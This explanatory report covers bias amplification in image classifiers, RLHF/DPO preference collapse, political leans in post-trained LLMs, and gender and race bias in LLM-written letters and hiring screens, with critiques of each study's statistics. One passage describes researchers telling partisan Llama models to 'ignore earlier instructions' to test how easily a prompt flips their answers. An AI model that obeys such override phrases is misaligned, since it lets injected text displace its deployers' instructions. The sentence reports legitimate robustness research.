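The face experiment held the model and the task fixed. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* varied both, using image classifiers and an artificial bias. The researchers divided the images into two classes, for example by randomly assigning half of the object types to each class. They then inverted some images to create two "groups", inverted and normal. In one version of the data, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the class.

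The trained models amplified the bias only when inversion was partly correlated with class. When the two were unrelated, there was no bias to amplify, and when inversion matched class perfectly, the bias was already at its maximum. On one of the datasets, the models weakened this maximum bias, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

Amplification also depended on whether the group or the class was easier to recognize. Inversion is easy to detect, and the models relied on it heavily early in training. They quickly became accurate on images that fit the pattern but stayed inaccurate on those that didn't. As they learned to recognize the objects, amplification fell. When the models instead had to predict inversion, with object type as the group, they weakened the bias early in training. The researchers also blended two pictures into one, with one picture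 determining the class and the other the group. The models weakened the bias when the class picture was more visible and began to amplify it when the group picture was.

Job applications resemble the risky case, since a first name is easy to read and merit is hard to judge. This is an analogy, though, because the study covered only binary image classification.

Model size and the amount of training data also affected amplification. It was lowest in medium-sized models, probably because the smallest had to rely on the easy clue, while the largest could use it alongside the object to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very little data, because a model that fails to learn a bias can't exaggerate it. Developers can tune these settings to limit amplification, though this sometimes reduces accuracy. For example, the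 setting that limits how large a model's parameters grow gave the least amplification at nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy.

Some of the theory defines amplification differently. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in error between two groups when one model is trained on both with the gap when a separate model is trained on each. It divides the first gap by the second, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For example, if the gap is 4 units with the shared model and 2 with the separate models, the ratio is 2.

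A mathematical analysis of a simplified linear model shows that the ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size and no misleading clue links group to outcome. The ratio was generally above 1 in models with more parameters than training examples, while models with fewer parameters than examples generally reduced the difference. The ratio stayed near 1 when training was very short or the parameters were strongly restrained.

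The image experiments used a different setup and a different measure of bias, which may explain why some of this seems to contradict them. In those experiments, the smallest models amplified bias, and amplification was strongest early in training. They built in a link between group and class and measured how often each group got each label, whereas Subramonian and colleagues left out such a link and measured accuracy. A grader could be equally accurate for two groups and still mark one of them down more often, so the two definitions aren't interchangeable.

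They also found a case in which a model's accuracy differed less between groups than the accuracy of its labels did. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits, colored red or green at random, into low and high numbers, with 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones mislabeled. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, but a model trained on both did about equally well on each color, because it could learn the shapes from the more accurate red labels. In the face experiment, by contrast, nearly all the data had noisy human labels, and the errors tended to go in the same direction.

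### Turning a 60/40 preference into 98/2

Post-training can sharpen a majority further. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model gives every answer a score, or reward. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, but penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with:

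$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer $y$ under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the starting model, and $r(y)$ is the reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

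$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see what this does to a split opinion, suppose that there are two possible answers, A and B, and that 60% of raters prefer A. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the share of raters who prefer A equals

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

For this to equal 0.6, $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ has to be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Dividing the solution for A by the solution for B then gives the odds of A after training:

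$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the odds of A are 1.5 and the model answers A 60% of the time, as the raters do. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model answers A about 98% of the time. With an even starting model, $\beta$ has exactly the same effect as temperature.

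Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, where the minority's preference almost vanishes from the output. They note that without any penalty, even a 51/49 split becomes 100/0. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this result as a theorem. The same formula describes the ideal result of direct preference optimization (DPO), even though that method uses no separate reward model.

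Xiao and colleagues emphasize a second cause, the starting model. If it answers A 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer B, the trained model still answers A about 98.5% of the time, even with $\beta$ at 1. When they compared random pairs of answers from two real models, the starting model very often assigned almost all of the probability to one answer. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer answers have much lower probabilities.

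This sharpening can turn into social bias if raters' preferences differ by group. Suppose raters choose between calling a candidate "dependable" and "a leader", and they prefer "dependable" 60% of the time for women and 50% for men. If the starting model uses the two descriptions equally often for both groups and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model calls 98% of women and 50% of men dependable, so a 10-point gap becomes a 48-point one.

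The calculation assumes that one reward per answer captures what all the raters prefer, that the reward model has learned those rewards accurately, that the language model can represent the ideal solution, and that training reaches it. Developers often stop training earlier, which limits the amplification. The calculation also treats the raters' 60/40 split as the right target. That makes sense for a question of values, but if 60% of raters recognize a correct sum, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is an improvement.

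Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with one that rewards varied answers, which in theory makes the model match the raters' split exactly. The pure version badly damaged the fluency of one of their two models, so they applied it only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model but did not remove it. On their measure, the mismatch was 1.57 in Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 after ordinary training, and 0.68 in OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

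### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether real training amplifies an imbalance of opinion. They used multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US surveys, keeping only those on which two groups had different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

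For each pair, they built 11 training sets in which the first group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They used half of the questions for training, in 25 reworded versions each, and held back the other half. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) in five ways. One used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the others followed SFT with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. The last stage used the unbalanced mixture, and any earlier stage used an even one.

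Their agreement score counts the questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer, $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model agreed with the two groups equally often. The amplification score is how much farther the agreement score is from 0.5 than the training mixture is, in the same direction. For example, after SFT on a set with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, or 12 points of amplification. If every question had the same 60/40 split, a model that always gave the majority answer would have scored 1.0, so training increased the imbalance without making it total.

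Averaged over models, pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%, the amplification scores in points were:

| Training | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The highest possible average is 25 points, since a model trained on 90% Democratic answers can exceed that share by at most 10 points. Amplification appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training method on the covered questions, but in only 2 of the 45 on the other questions. On those other questions, the models still leaned toward the group that dominated the training set, so their opinions had spread to new topics, but the lean was usually weaker than the imbalance in the data. An organization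 that trains a model on many examples about a topic should therefore worry most about amplification on that topic.

GRPO's weak amplification is surprising because Liu and colleagues ran it without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in theory should produce complete collapse. They suggest that when nearly all the answers in a GRPO group choose the same option, the rewards differ too little for the model to learn much. DPO makes models very confident, so a GRPO stage after DPO may have little effect. Training may also have stopped long before the model could collapse.

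Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They still acquired a lean, but their agreement scores roughly matched the mixture in the training data. For the SFT and DPO examples, Liu and colleagues told another model, GPT-5.4, to write reasoning that argued for a given answer. Models that learn to reason in other ways might behave differently.

### How solid is the result?

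Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with new random seeds, started with models that had already been through ordinary post-training, or added five general-knowledge examples for every opinion. It was stronger on average when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of only a small set of added ones.

Other checks weaken the finding. The main scores count only the option a model rates most probable, so even a slight lean toward the majority answer counts as choosing it every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification was lower for all five kinds of training and fell most for SFT. This can change how the methods rank, so the table is better evidence that amplification occurs than of which method causes the most.

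The models had also partly learned to favor certain option numbers. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the relationship between training mixture and agreement usually reversed. A model with a stable political opinion would have kept choosing the same option text in its new position. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the relationship, especially for models trained beyond SFT.

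Favoring one party's opinions is also different from prejudice against a group of people. On three standard tests of social bias, the models' scores did not consistently vary with the political opinions they favored. So the study shows that small models can amplify an imbalance in values when they pick from a list. It doesn't show how strongly larger models amplify such an imbalance, or whether the effect appears when a model writes advice in its own words.

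### Removing a lean and passing it on

Liu and colleagues next tested whether further training could undo a political lean, using 11 versions of Llama whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. After a second round of SFT on a close to balanced training set, every version agreed equally with both parties. DPO preserved more of the old lean, so a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become balanced.

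Leans were hardest to remove when training combined DPO and GRPO. After SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, no final mixture restored balance in 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 versions of Qwen, and 8 versions of OLMo. The same sequence amplified least when it started from a balanced model, but that low amplification score doesn't mean it would correct a model that already leans one way.

A model's early training also affected how easily a prompt could change its answers. The researchers instructed Democratic-leaning versions of Llama to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Versions that had leaned Democratic since their first round of training switched on 14% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 39% for versions that had begun neutral and moved toward the Democrats in a second round. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore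 differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers.

Leans also passed from one model to another through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leans answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The students trained on those answers and saw no survey questions in that training. On the survey questions covered in the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 points. Students of opposite teachers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

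That is a small part of the original difference, but it had the same direction for every kind of teacher training, test, pair of groups and student model. A developer who checks training data only for political content would miss it. It is also unclear whether such leans build up over generations when models are repeatedly trained on model output.

### Stereotypes that post-training leaves alone

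Ordinary post-training seems to affect stereotypes much less. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The study gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and recorded which sentence it assigned a higher probability.

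In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text. It then stayed roughly level through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some kinds of bias. The preference also tended to be stronger where the stereotypical words appeared together more often in the training text, as would be expected if the model were simply reproducing that text.

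These results probably differ from Liu and colleagues' because of the training data. In their final training stage, Liu and colleagues trained models on one group's answers to disputed questions, while Yahia and colleagues studied checkpoints from general-purpose training. The two studies also measured different things. Yahia and colleagues did not compare how strong a stereotype was in the model and in the text, so their stable scores could mean either that the model reproduced the stereotype or that it amplified it early in training and the amplification persisted.

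Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address stereotypes during pre-training, but their comparison of 25 training datasets shows that the effects of changing the data can be hard to predict. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents that an automatic filter rated highest raised the overall score on one test by 3.70 percentage points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, the overall score on that test varied by 3.94 points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

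## Do models write more biased evaluations than people do?

The stereotype tests that Yahia and colleagues used don't measure bias in the text a model writes itself. In a reference letter, any bias lies in which strengths are mentioned and how they are described. Researchers have found gender differences of this kind in letters, résumés and essay feedback written by models. It is much less certain that people would have written more fairly, because none of the main studies had people and models write about the same candidates.

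### Counting words

The simplest measures count words. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, used the odds ratio, which compares how common a word is in letters about men and in letters about women:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{m/(M-m)}{f/(F-f)}$$

For a given adjective, $m$ is the number of times it appears in the men's letters and $M$ is the total number of adjectives in those letters. The same counts for the women's letters are $f$ and $F$. Suppose "ambitious" accounts for 40 of 2,000 adjectives about men and 20 of 2,000 about women. The odds are 40/1,960 and 20/1,980, so the odds ratio is about 2.02. A ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of men's letters.

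Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave little more than a name, a gender, an age and an occupation. That was too few letters to test words individually, so they grouped words into nine lists.

| Word list | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
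| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

The pattern fits the stereotype, but several ratios are close to 1. Without margins of error, a ratio like the 1.07 for leadership could easily be due to chance.

Word lists also ignore context. "She has yet to lead a project" counts as a mention of leadership. In another of the study's letters, ChatGPT described a man as "unafraid to speak his mind", which is agentic but contains no obvious leadership word. Sentiment scores, which rate how positive a text is, don't solve this because nearly every sentence in a reference letter is praise, whether it says "she is a joy to work with" or "he is a natural leader".

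### Classifying whole sentences

A trained classifier reads a whole sentence and labels it agentic or communal. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested four methods on sentences whose labels they knew:

| Method | Sentences labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching words against lists | 46.65% |
| Sentiment score | 52.28% |
| The classifier from the 2023 study | 66.49% |
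| Their own classifier | 91.69% |

With two labels, guessing would get about half the sentences right, so the first two methods were close to useless here.

To train their classifier, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies, each in both an agentic and a communal style. Two people then checked the labels. Because every sentence appeared in both styles, the classifier had little opportunity to associate "he" itself with agency. But they trained and tested it on ChatGPT's prose, so it may be less accurate on text that people wrote.

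A text's score is its percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones. If 70% of the sentences in men's letters are agentic and 30% are communal, the men's score is 40. If the split in women's letters is 60/40, the women's score is 20. The scores then differ by 20 points, although the share of agentic sentences differs by only 10 percentage points.

Wan and Chang compare several groups at once, such as Black women and White men, by calculating the variance of the groups' scores. Variance is based on squared differences, so doubling every difference quadruples it. It also doesn't show which groups scored higher, so a model that describes women as more agentic than men can have the same variance as one that does the opposite.

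### Letters written from a biography

People who ask a model for a letter usually give it some facts. In the main part of the 2023 study, Wan and colleagues ran a paired audit, giving the models biographies adapted from Wikipedia, each in a male and a female version. They collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, a smaller open model.

Researchers measured the percentage of sentences that were formal, positive or agentic in letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca. For each measure, they divided the difference between men and women by its standard error to get a t-value. Men scored higher on agency in both models' letters, with t-values of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. Differences that large are almost impossible by chance. The evidence for formality and positivity was weaker and depended on the model. ChatGPT's t-values were 1.48 for formality and 5.93 for positivity,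 and Alpaca's were 3.04 and 1.47.

A t-value grows with the number of letters, so it doesn't show how large a difference is. If the letters were split evenly between genders, a t-value of 10.47 corresponds to about 0.27 standard deviations, and 8.42 to about 0.26. Both differences are small and would be hard to notice in a single pair of letters. The classifier used to measure these differences later got only 66% of sentences right.

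The individual words only partly fit gender stereotypes. The words most typical of ChatGPT's letters about women included "warm", "emotional" and "beauty", but also "trailblazer" and "icon". Those most typical of its letters about men included "expert" and "integrity", along with "humble" and "kind". In a further test, Wan and colleagues found that the typical words were associated with gender stereotypes, but they tested only words that already fitted one of their nine trait lists, which makes a stereotyped result more likely.

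### Are the invented sentences more biased?

Models often add claims that the biography doesn't contain. If a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks facts, these added claims should be more biased than the rest of the letter. Wan and colleagues used a second model to check whether the biography supported each sentence, and treated unsupported sentences as invented. They then compared the invented sentences with the whole letter, separately for men and women.

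The paper concluded that the invented sentences amplified gender bias. In ChatGPT's letters about women, for example, these sentences were significantly less agentic than the letters as a whole. But the tests were one-sided. They checked only whether the invented sentences scored lower in women's letters and higher in men's. In such a test, a p-value close to 1 is strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction. The p-value for agency in the men's letters was 1.00, so the men's invented sentences were less agentic too.

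Reading all the p-values this way gives the same pattern throughout:

| Invented sentences compared with the whole letter | ChatGPT, women | ChatGPT, men | Alpaca, women | Alpaca, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Positivity | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Agency | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

In every case, the invented content shifted in the same direction for both genders. A likely reason is that the biography contains career facts but not general praise such as "a joy to work with", regardless of whom the letter is about.

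Invented sentences amplify bias only if the gap between men and women is wider in them than in the supported sentences. Suppose 70% of supported sentences about men and 60% of those about women are agentic, and the figures for invented sentences are 50% and 40%. Both gaps are 10 points, so the invented sentences add no bias. The test on the women's letters would still indicate amplification, because their invented sentences are less agentic than the letters as a whole. The 2023 study therefore shows that the letters differ by gender, but not that invention widens the difference.

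### The missing human letters

Wan and Chang's benchmark is the most direct attempt to compare models with people. It has 2,400 prompts for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt gives a gender, a race and details such as a name and an occupation or department. Wan and Chang ran it on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In all three kinds of text, the gap in agency between men and women was larger in the models' writing than in the texts used for comparison.

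For letters, though, models wrote both sets of texts. Wan and Chang found no large public collection of human reference letters, so they compared against letters that ChatGPT and Alpaca had written from biographies for the 2023 study. The benchmark prompts contained few facts about the candidate and the earlier prompts contained many, so the larger gap in the benchmark letters may mean that models rely more on stereotypes when the prompt gives less information about someone.

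The other two comparisons did use human writing (published biographies and student reviews from the website RateMyProfessors), but the people who wrote it knew something about their subjects. A surgeon's biographer can describe a real career, while a model given only a name, a gender, a race and the word "surgeon" has to make one up. The men and women described in the human texts are also different people, whose careers and teaching may actually differ.

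The benchmark is more useful for comparing how the models write about different groups. In reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3, Black professors had the lowest agency scores of any racial group, and Black women scored especially low. An audit that checked gender and race separately could underestimate how low Black women's scores were. All three models are old, however, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

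### Telling a model to avoid bias

Wan and Chang tested an instruction to avoid bias, which many users would try adding, and concluded that it often made the bias worse. The effect was uneven in their scores for reference letters. These scores are variances, and zero means no difference between groups.

| Model | Gender: without instruction | Gender: with instruction | Race: without instruction | Race: with instruction |
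|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.56 | 3.15 | 8.02 | 51.36 |
| Mistral | 59.06 | 69.88 | 7.90 | 47.24 |
| Llama 3 | 44.93 | 23.65 | 26.29 | 20.3 |

The instruction nearly removed ChatGPT's gender differences but increased its racial differences more than sixfold. The overall score rose in five of the nine combinations of model and text type, while the gender score rose in only two, both for Mistral. The claim that such instructions backfire therefore applies mostly to race and to combinations of race and gender.

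Variance doesn't show which group is favored, so a higher score could also mean that the model overcorrected and described the disadvantaged group as more agentic than the others. That would still be unequal treatment, but a developer would need to fix it differently. Wan and Chang averaged each score over three runs, which is too few to tell how much of a change is noise.

### Thirty-five thousand résumés

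*Automating inequality?*, a newer and much larger study by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, appeared in PNAS in November 2026. The researchers had registered the design in advance as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024). In the registered design, the prompts say that a job seeker is a woman or a man, or don't mention gender. The models then both write and screen the résumés.

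Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the main experiment, or 60 per occupation for each model. The researchers removed direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess which gender the prompt had given. The classifier was right 81% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the prompts were evenly split.

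The 81% figure measures how consistently the résumés differ, not how much the differences matter, because a classifier could reach it by combining many harmless clues. It does show that deleting names and pronouns from a finished document is not enough to hide someone's gender. Including specific details about education and experience in the prompt reduced some of the differences in content, which fits the idea that models rely on stereotypes when they have few facts.

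When the models screened applicants, the average difference between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, comments on the study and puts the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. He therefore recommends auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time.

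The salaries the models recommended also differed by an average of 1.6%, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. Carrasco Farré notes that this is far smaller than the real pay gap. But the real gap also reflects differences in people's jobs and working hours, so the comparison doesn't show that models are fairer than recruiters.

Instructions didn't help much here either. Asking the models to be neutral barely changed the results, and asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original difference. The results also varied by model and by whether the prompt stated a candidate's gender or only implied it with a name. The experiment was in English and used the US labor market as its reference, so its figures may not apply to other languages or labor markets.

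### Hiding gender before the model writes

Masking gender cues should work better before a model writes than afterward. In the 2023 study of letters by Wan and colleagues, the paired biographies differed only in name and gender. If those details had been removed, the model would have received the same text for both candidates, and any difference between the letters would have been random. A program could then have put the name and pronouns back into the finished letter.

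Real biographies are harder to mask. A women's college, a parental leave or a sports team can reveal gender, and removing every such clue could also remove achievements that belong in the letter. Masking also doesn't correct bias in the notes the model works from. If the notes come from a manager who praised women for helping and men for leading, a model that follows them faithfully will repeat that bias.

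### Feedback on essays

Gender cues can affect evaluations of work as well as of people. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, had six models give feedback on 600 student essays. In one experiment, they replaced gendered words in the essays, such as "he" with "she" or "cowboys" with "cowgirls". In the other, they changed the description of the student in the prompt without changing the essays.

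To compare the feedback, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (here 3,072 of them) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Du and colleagues then shuffled the feedback into random pairs 5,000 times to estimate the average distance expected by chance.

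Replacing male words with female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, but replacing female words with male ones made no significant difference. Changing the description of the student shifted the feedback from only three models, by 0.20 standard deviations for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama-3-8B.

These distances are hard to interpret as bias. Feedback often repeats words from the essay, so feedback on an essay about cowgirls will differ from feedback on one about cowboys even if the advice is identical. The gendered words often referred to people in the essay rather than its author. In the second experiment, the prompt described John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school, so the type of school changed along with the student's gender.

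In the shuffling test, random pairs usually combine feedback on different essays, so they should be much farther apart than matched pairs, which combine feedback on two versions of one essay. But after the male words were replaced, the matched pairs were slightly farther apart than the random ones. When Du and colleagues ran unaltered essays through GPT-5 mini twice, the matched and random distances were almost the same (0.1610 and 0.1612). The calculation may therefore not have compared matched feedback as the paper describes, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

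A distance also doesn't measure who got the better feedback, so the researchers examined samples from two models. Llama-3-8B used second-person pronouns such as "you" 15.78 times per 100 words after the switch to female words, up from 8.54. GPT-4o mini gave male students more optional suggestions ("you could") and female students more direct orders ("avoid overly complex sentences"). But its measured rate of language that supports a student's independence was 28 for male students, 27.1 for female students and 25.5 for students of unstated gender. If the small gap between male and female students is evidence of bias against girls, the lower rate for students of unstated gender is evidence of a larger bias against them.

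The study had no teachers write feedback on the same essays, so it can't show whether the models increased a human bias.

### Does the wording change what happens to people?

Agentic wording matters only if it affects decisions, and research on letters written by people suggests that it might. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* describes a study of academics in which candidates whose letters portrayed them as outstanding were more likely to get a place at a top university, while those whose letters stressed hard work were less likely to. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for scientific quality. But a referee may call someone brilliant because of something that publication records don't capture, and in that case the candidate might have succeeded even with a plainer letter.

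An experiment can separate the effect of wording from differences between candidates. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, showed 672 people similar résumés from "Jennifer" and "John" for a job as a financial analyst. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate with an AI tool that suggested short phrases. The tool always suggested neutral phrases for John. For Jennifer, participants were randomly assigned to receive neutral phrases, phrases about warmth such as "friendly and approachable", or phrases about competence such as "confident in financial analysis".

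Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer. Suggestions about competence, compared with neutral ones, raised the share of competence words by 3 percentage points, or about five words in an average evaluation.

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Chose to hire Jennifer | Average salary for Jennifer | Average salary for John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
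| Warm | 39.7% | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competent | 44.6% | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

The salary gap was statistically significant with neutral and warm suggestions but not with competent ones, and Liu, Lee and Bai conclude that competent wording eliminated it. That conclusion is too strong, because testing each gap separately, as they did, doesn't show that the gaps differ. The gap was also smaller with warm wording than with neutral wording, though it should have been larger if warm language lowers a woman's pay.

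The effects on impressions were clearer but mixed. Participants with competent suggestions chose Jennifer as the person they would trust to lead a difficult project 98 times, compared with 75 times for those with warm suggestions. But only 126 said they would rather work with her than with John, compared with 158 in the warm group and 149 in the neutral group. More agentic letters for women might therefore make people more likely to trust them to lead but less likely to want to work with them.

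The experiment also differed from the way employers use reference letters. Participants judged candidates after writing about them, and had their own evaluations in front of them as they rated each candidate's traits, whereas an employer usually reads someone else's letter alongside other evidence. The participants were members of an online panel with no stake in the outcome.

The differences in hiring were well within what chance would produce. But with about 220 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. Detecting the 5-point difference between warm and competent wording would take about 1,500 people per group, so wording could still have an effect of that size on who gets hired.

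## Do models score and select people more unequally than people do?

Employers can also have a model score or shortlist candidates directly. Only one large résumé audit allows a fairly close comparison with real employers. In it, most recent models had smaller racial gaps than the employers did, and every significant gap in a recent model favored Black candidates. Results from other audits conflict, even on which groups models favor. In one, models favored White names over Black names in 85% of tests. In another, models favored women and gave Black men lower scores. Most models favored men in a third audit, and every model favored women in a fourth. The researchers gave the models very different tasks, which explains much of the conflict.

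### Familiar names

The 85% figure comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested three embedding models, the kind search tools use to rank documents by similarity. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on 554 résumés and had each model compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they kept the most similar 10% of résumés and tested whether one group appeared among them significantly more often than another. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

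These percentages count tests, so they show how often the models favored a group but not by how much. If the samples were large enough, a model that chose White candidates 52% of the time in every test could be counted as favoring them in 100% of tests. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's résumés were "selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. This means that White men had a significant advantage in all 27 tests of that pair (three models in nine occupations). The shortlists could still have included many Black men.

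The result also depended on how common the names were. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. When they switched to equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have favored names that are common in text. That would still hurt many Black applicants, because distinctively Black names are rarer in the United States, but it would need a different fix from a preference for White people.

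Familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences, though. The Black women's names were about as common as the Black men's, yet the women's names had the advantage in 66.7% of tests and the men's in 14.8%.

### Scores, cutoffs and forced choices

Jiafu An and colleagues tested chatbots instead and also found that Black men did worst. They describe the study in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article on the economics website VoxDev. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and had five models score them from 0 to 100. Compared with otherwise identical White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.379 points more, White women 0.223 more and Black men 0.303 less. All five models favored women, by varying amounts.

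Even a third of a point can affect who advances, because employers use cutoffs. Suppose an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, which in this study was about 35% of applicants. An and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would then raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. Most candidates score too far above or below 80 for the bias to change their result.

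When two candidates are similar, even a small bias can decide which one is chosen. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised this to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference disappeared.

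The preference for women also nearly disappeared when the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. One likely reason is that a ten-point scale allows ties, so two copies of a CV can get the same number even if the model slightly prefers one. A forced choice turns that slight preference into a decision. Forced choices were also affected by the order of the candidates. The models chose whoever came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had.

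Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, left out the CVs. They showed six small open models 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and asked which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". Ministral chose the woman for 1.4% of the jobs, Llama-3.1 for 41.0% and Gemma for 87.3%. When nothing else separates the candidates, always picking the likelier answer can turn a slight preference into a near-total one, so numbers this extreme don't necessarily indicate strong prejudice.

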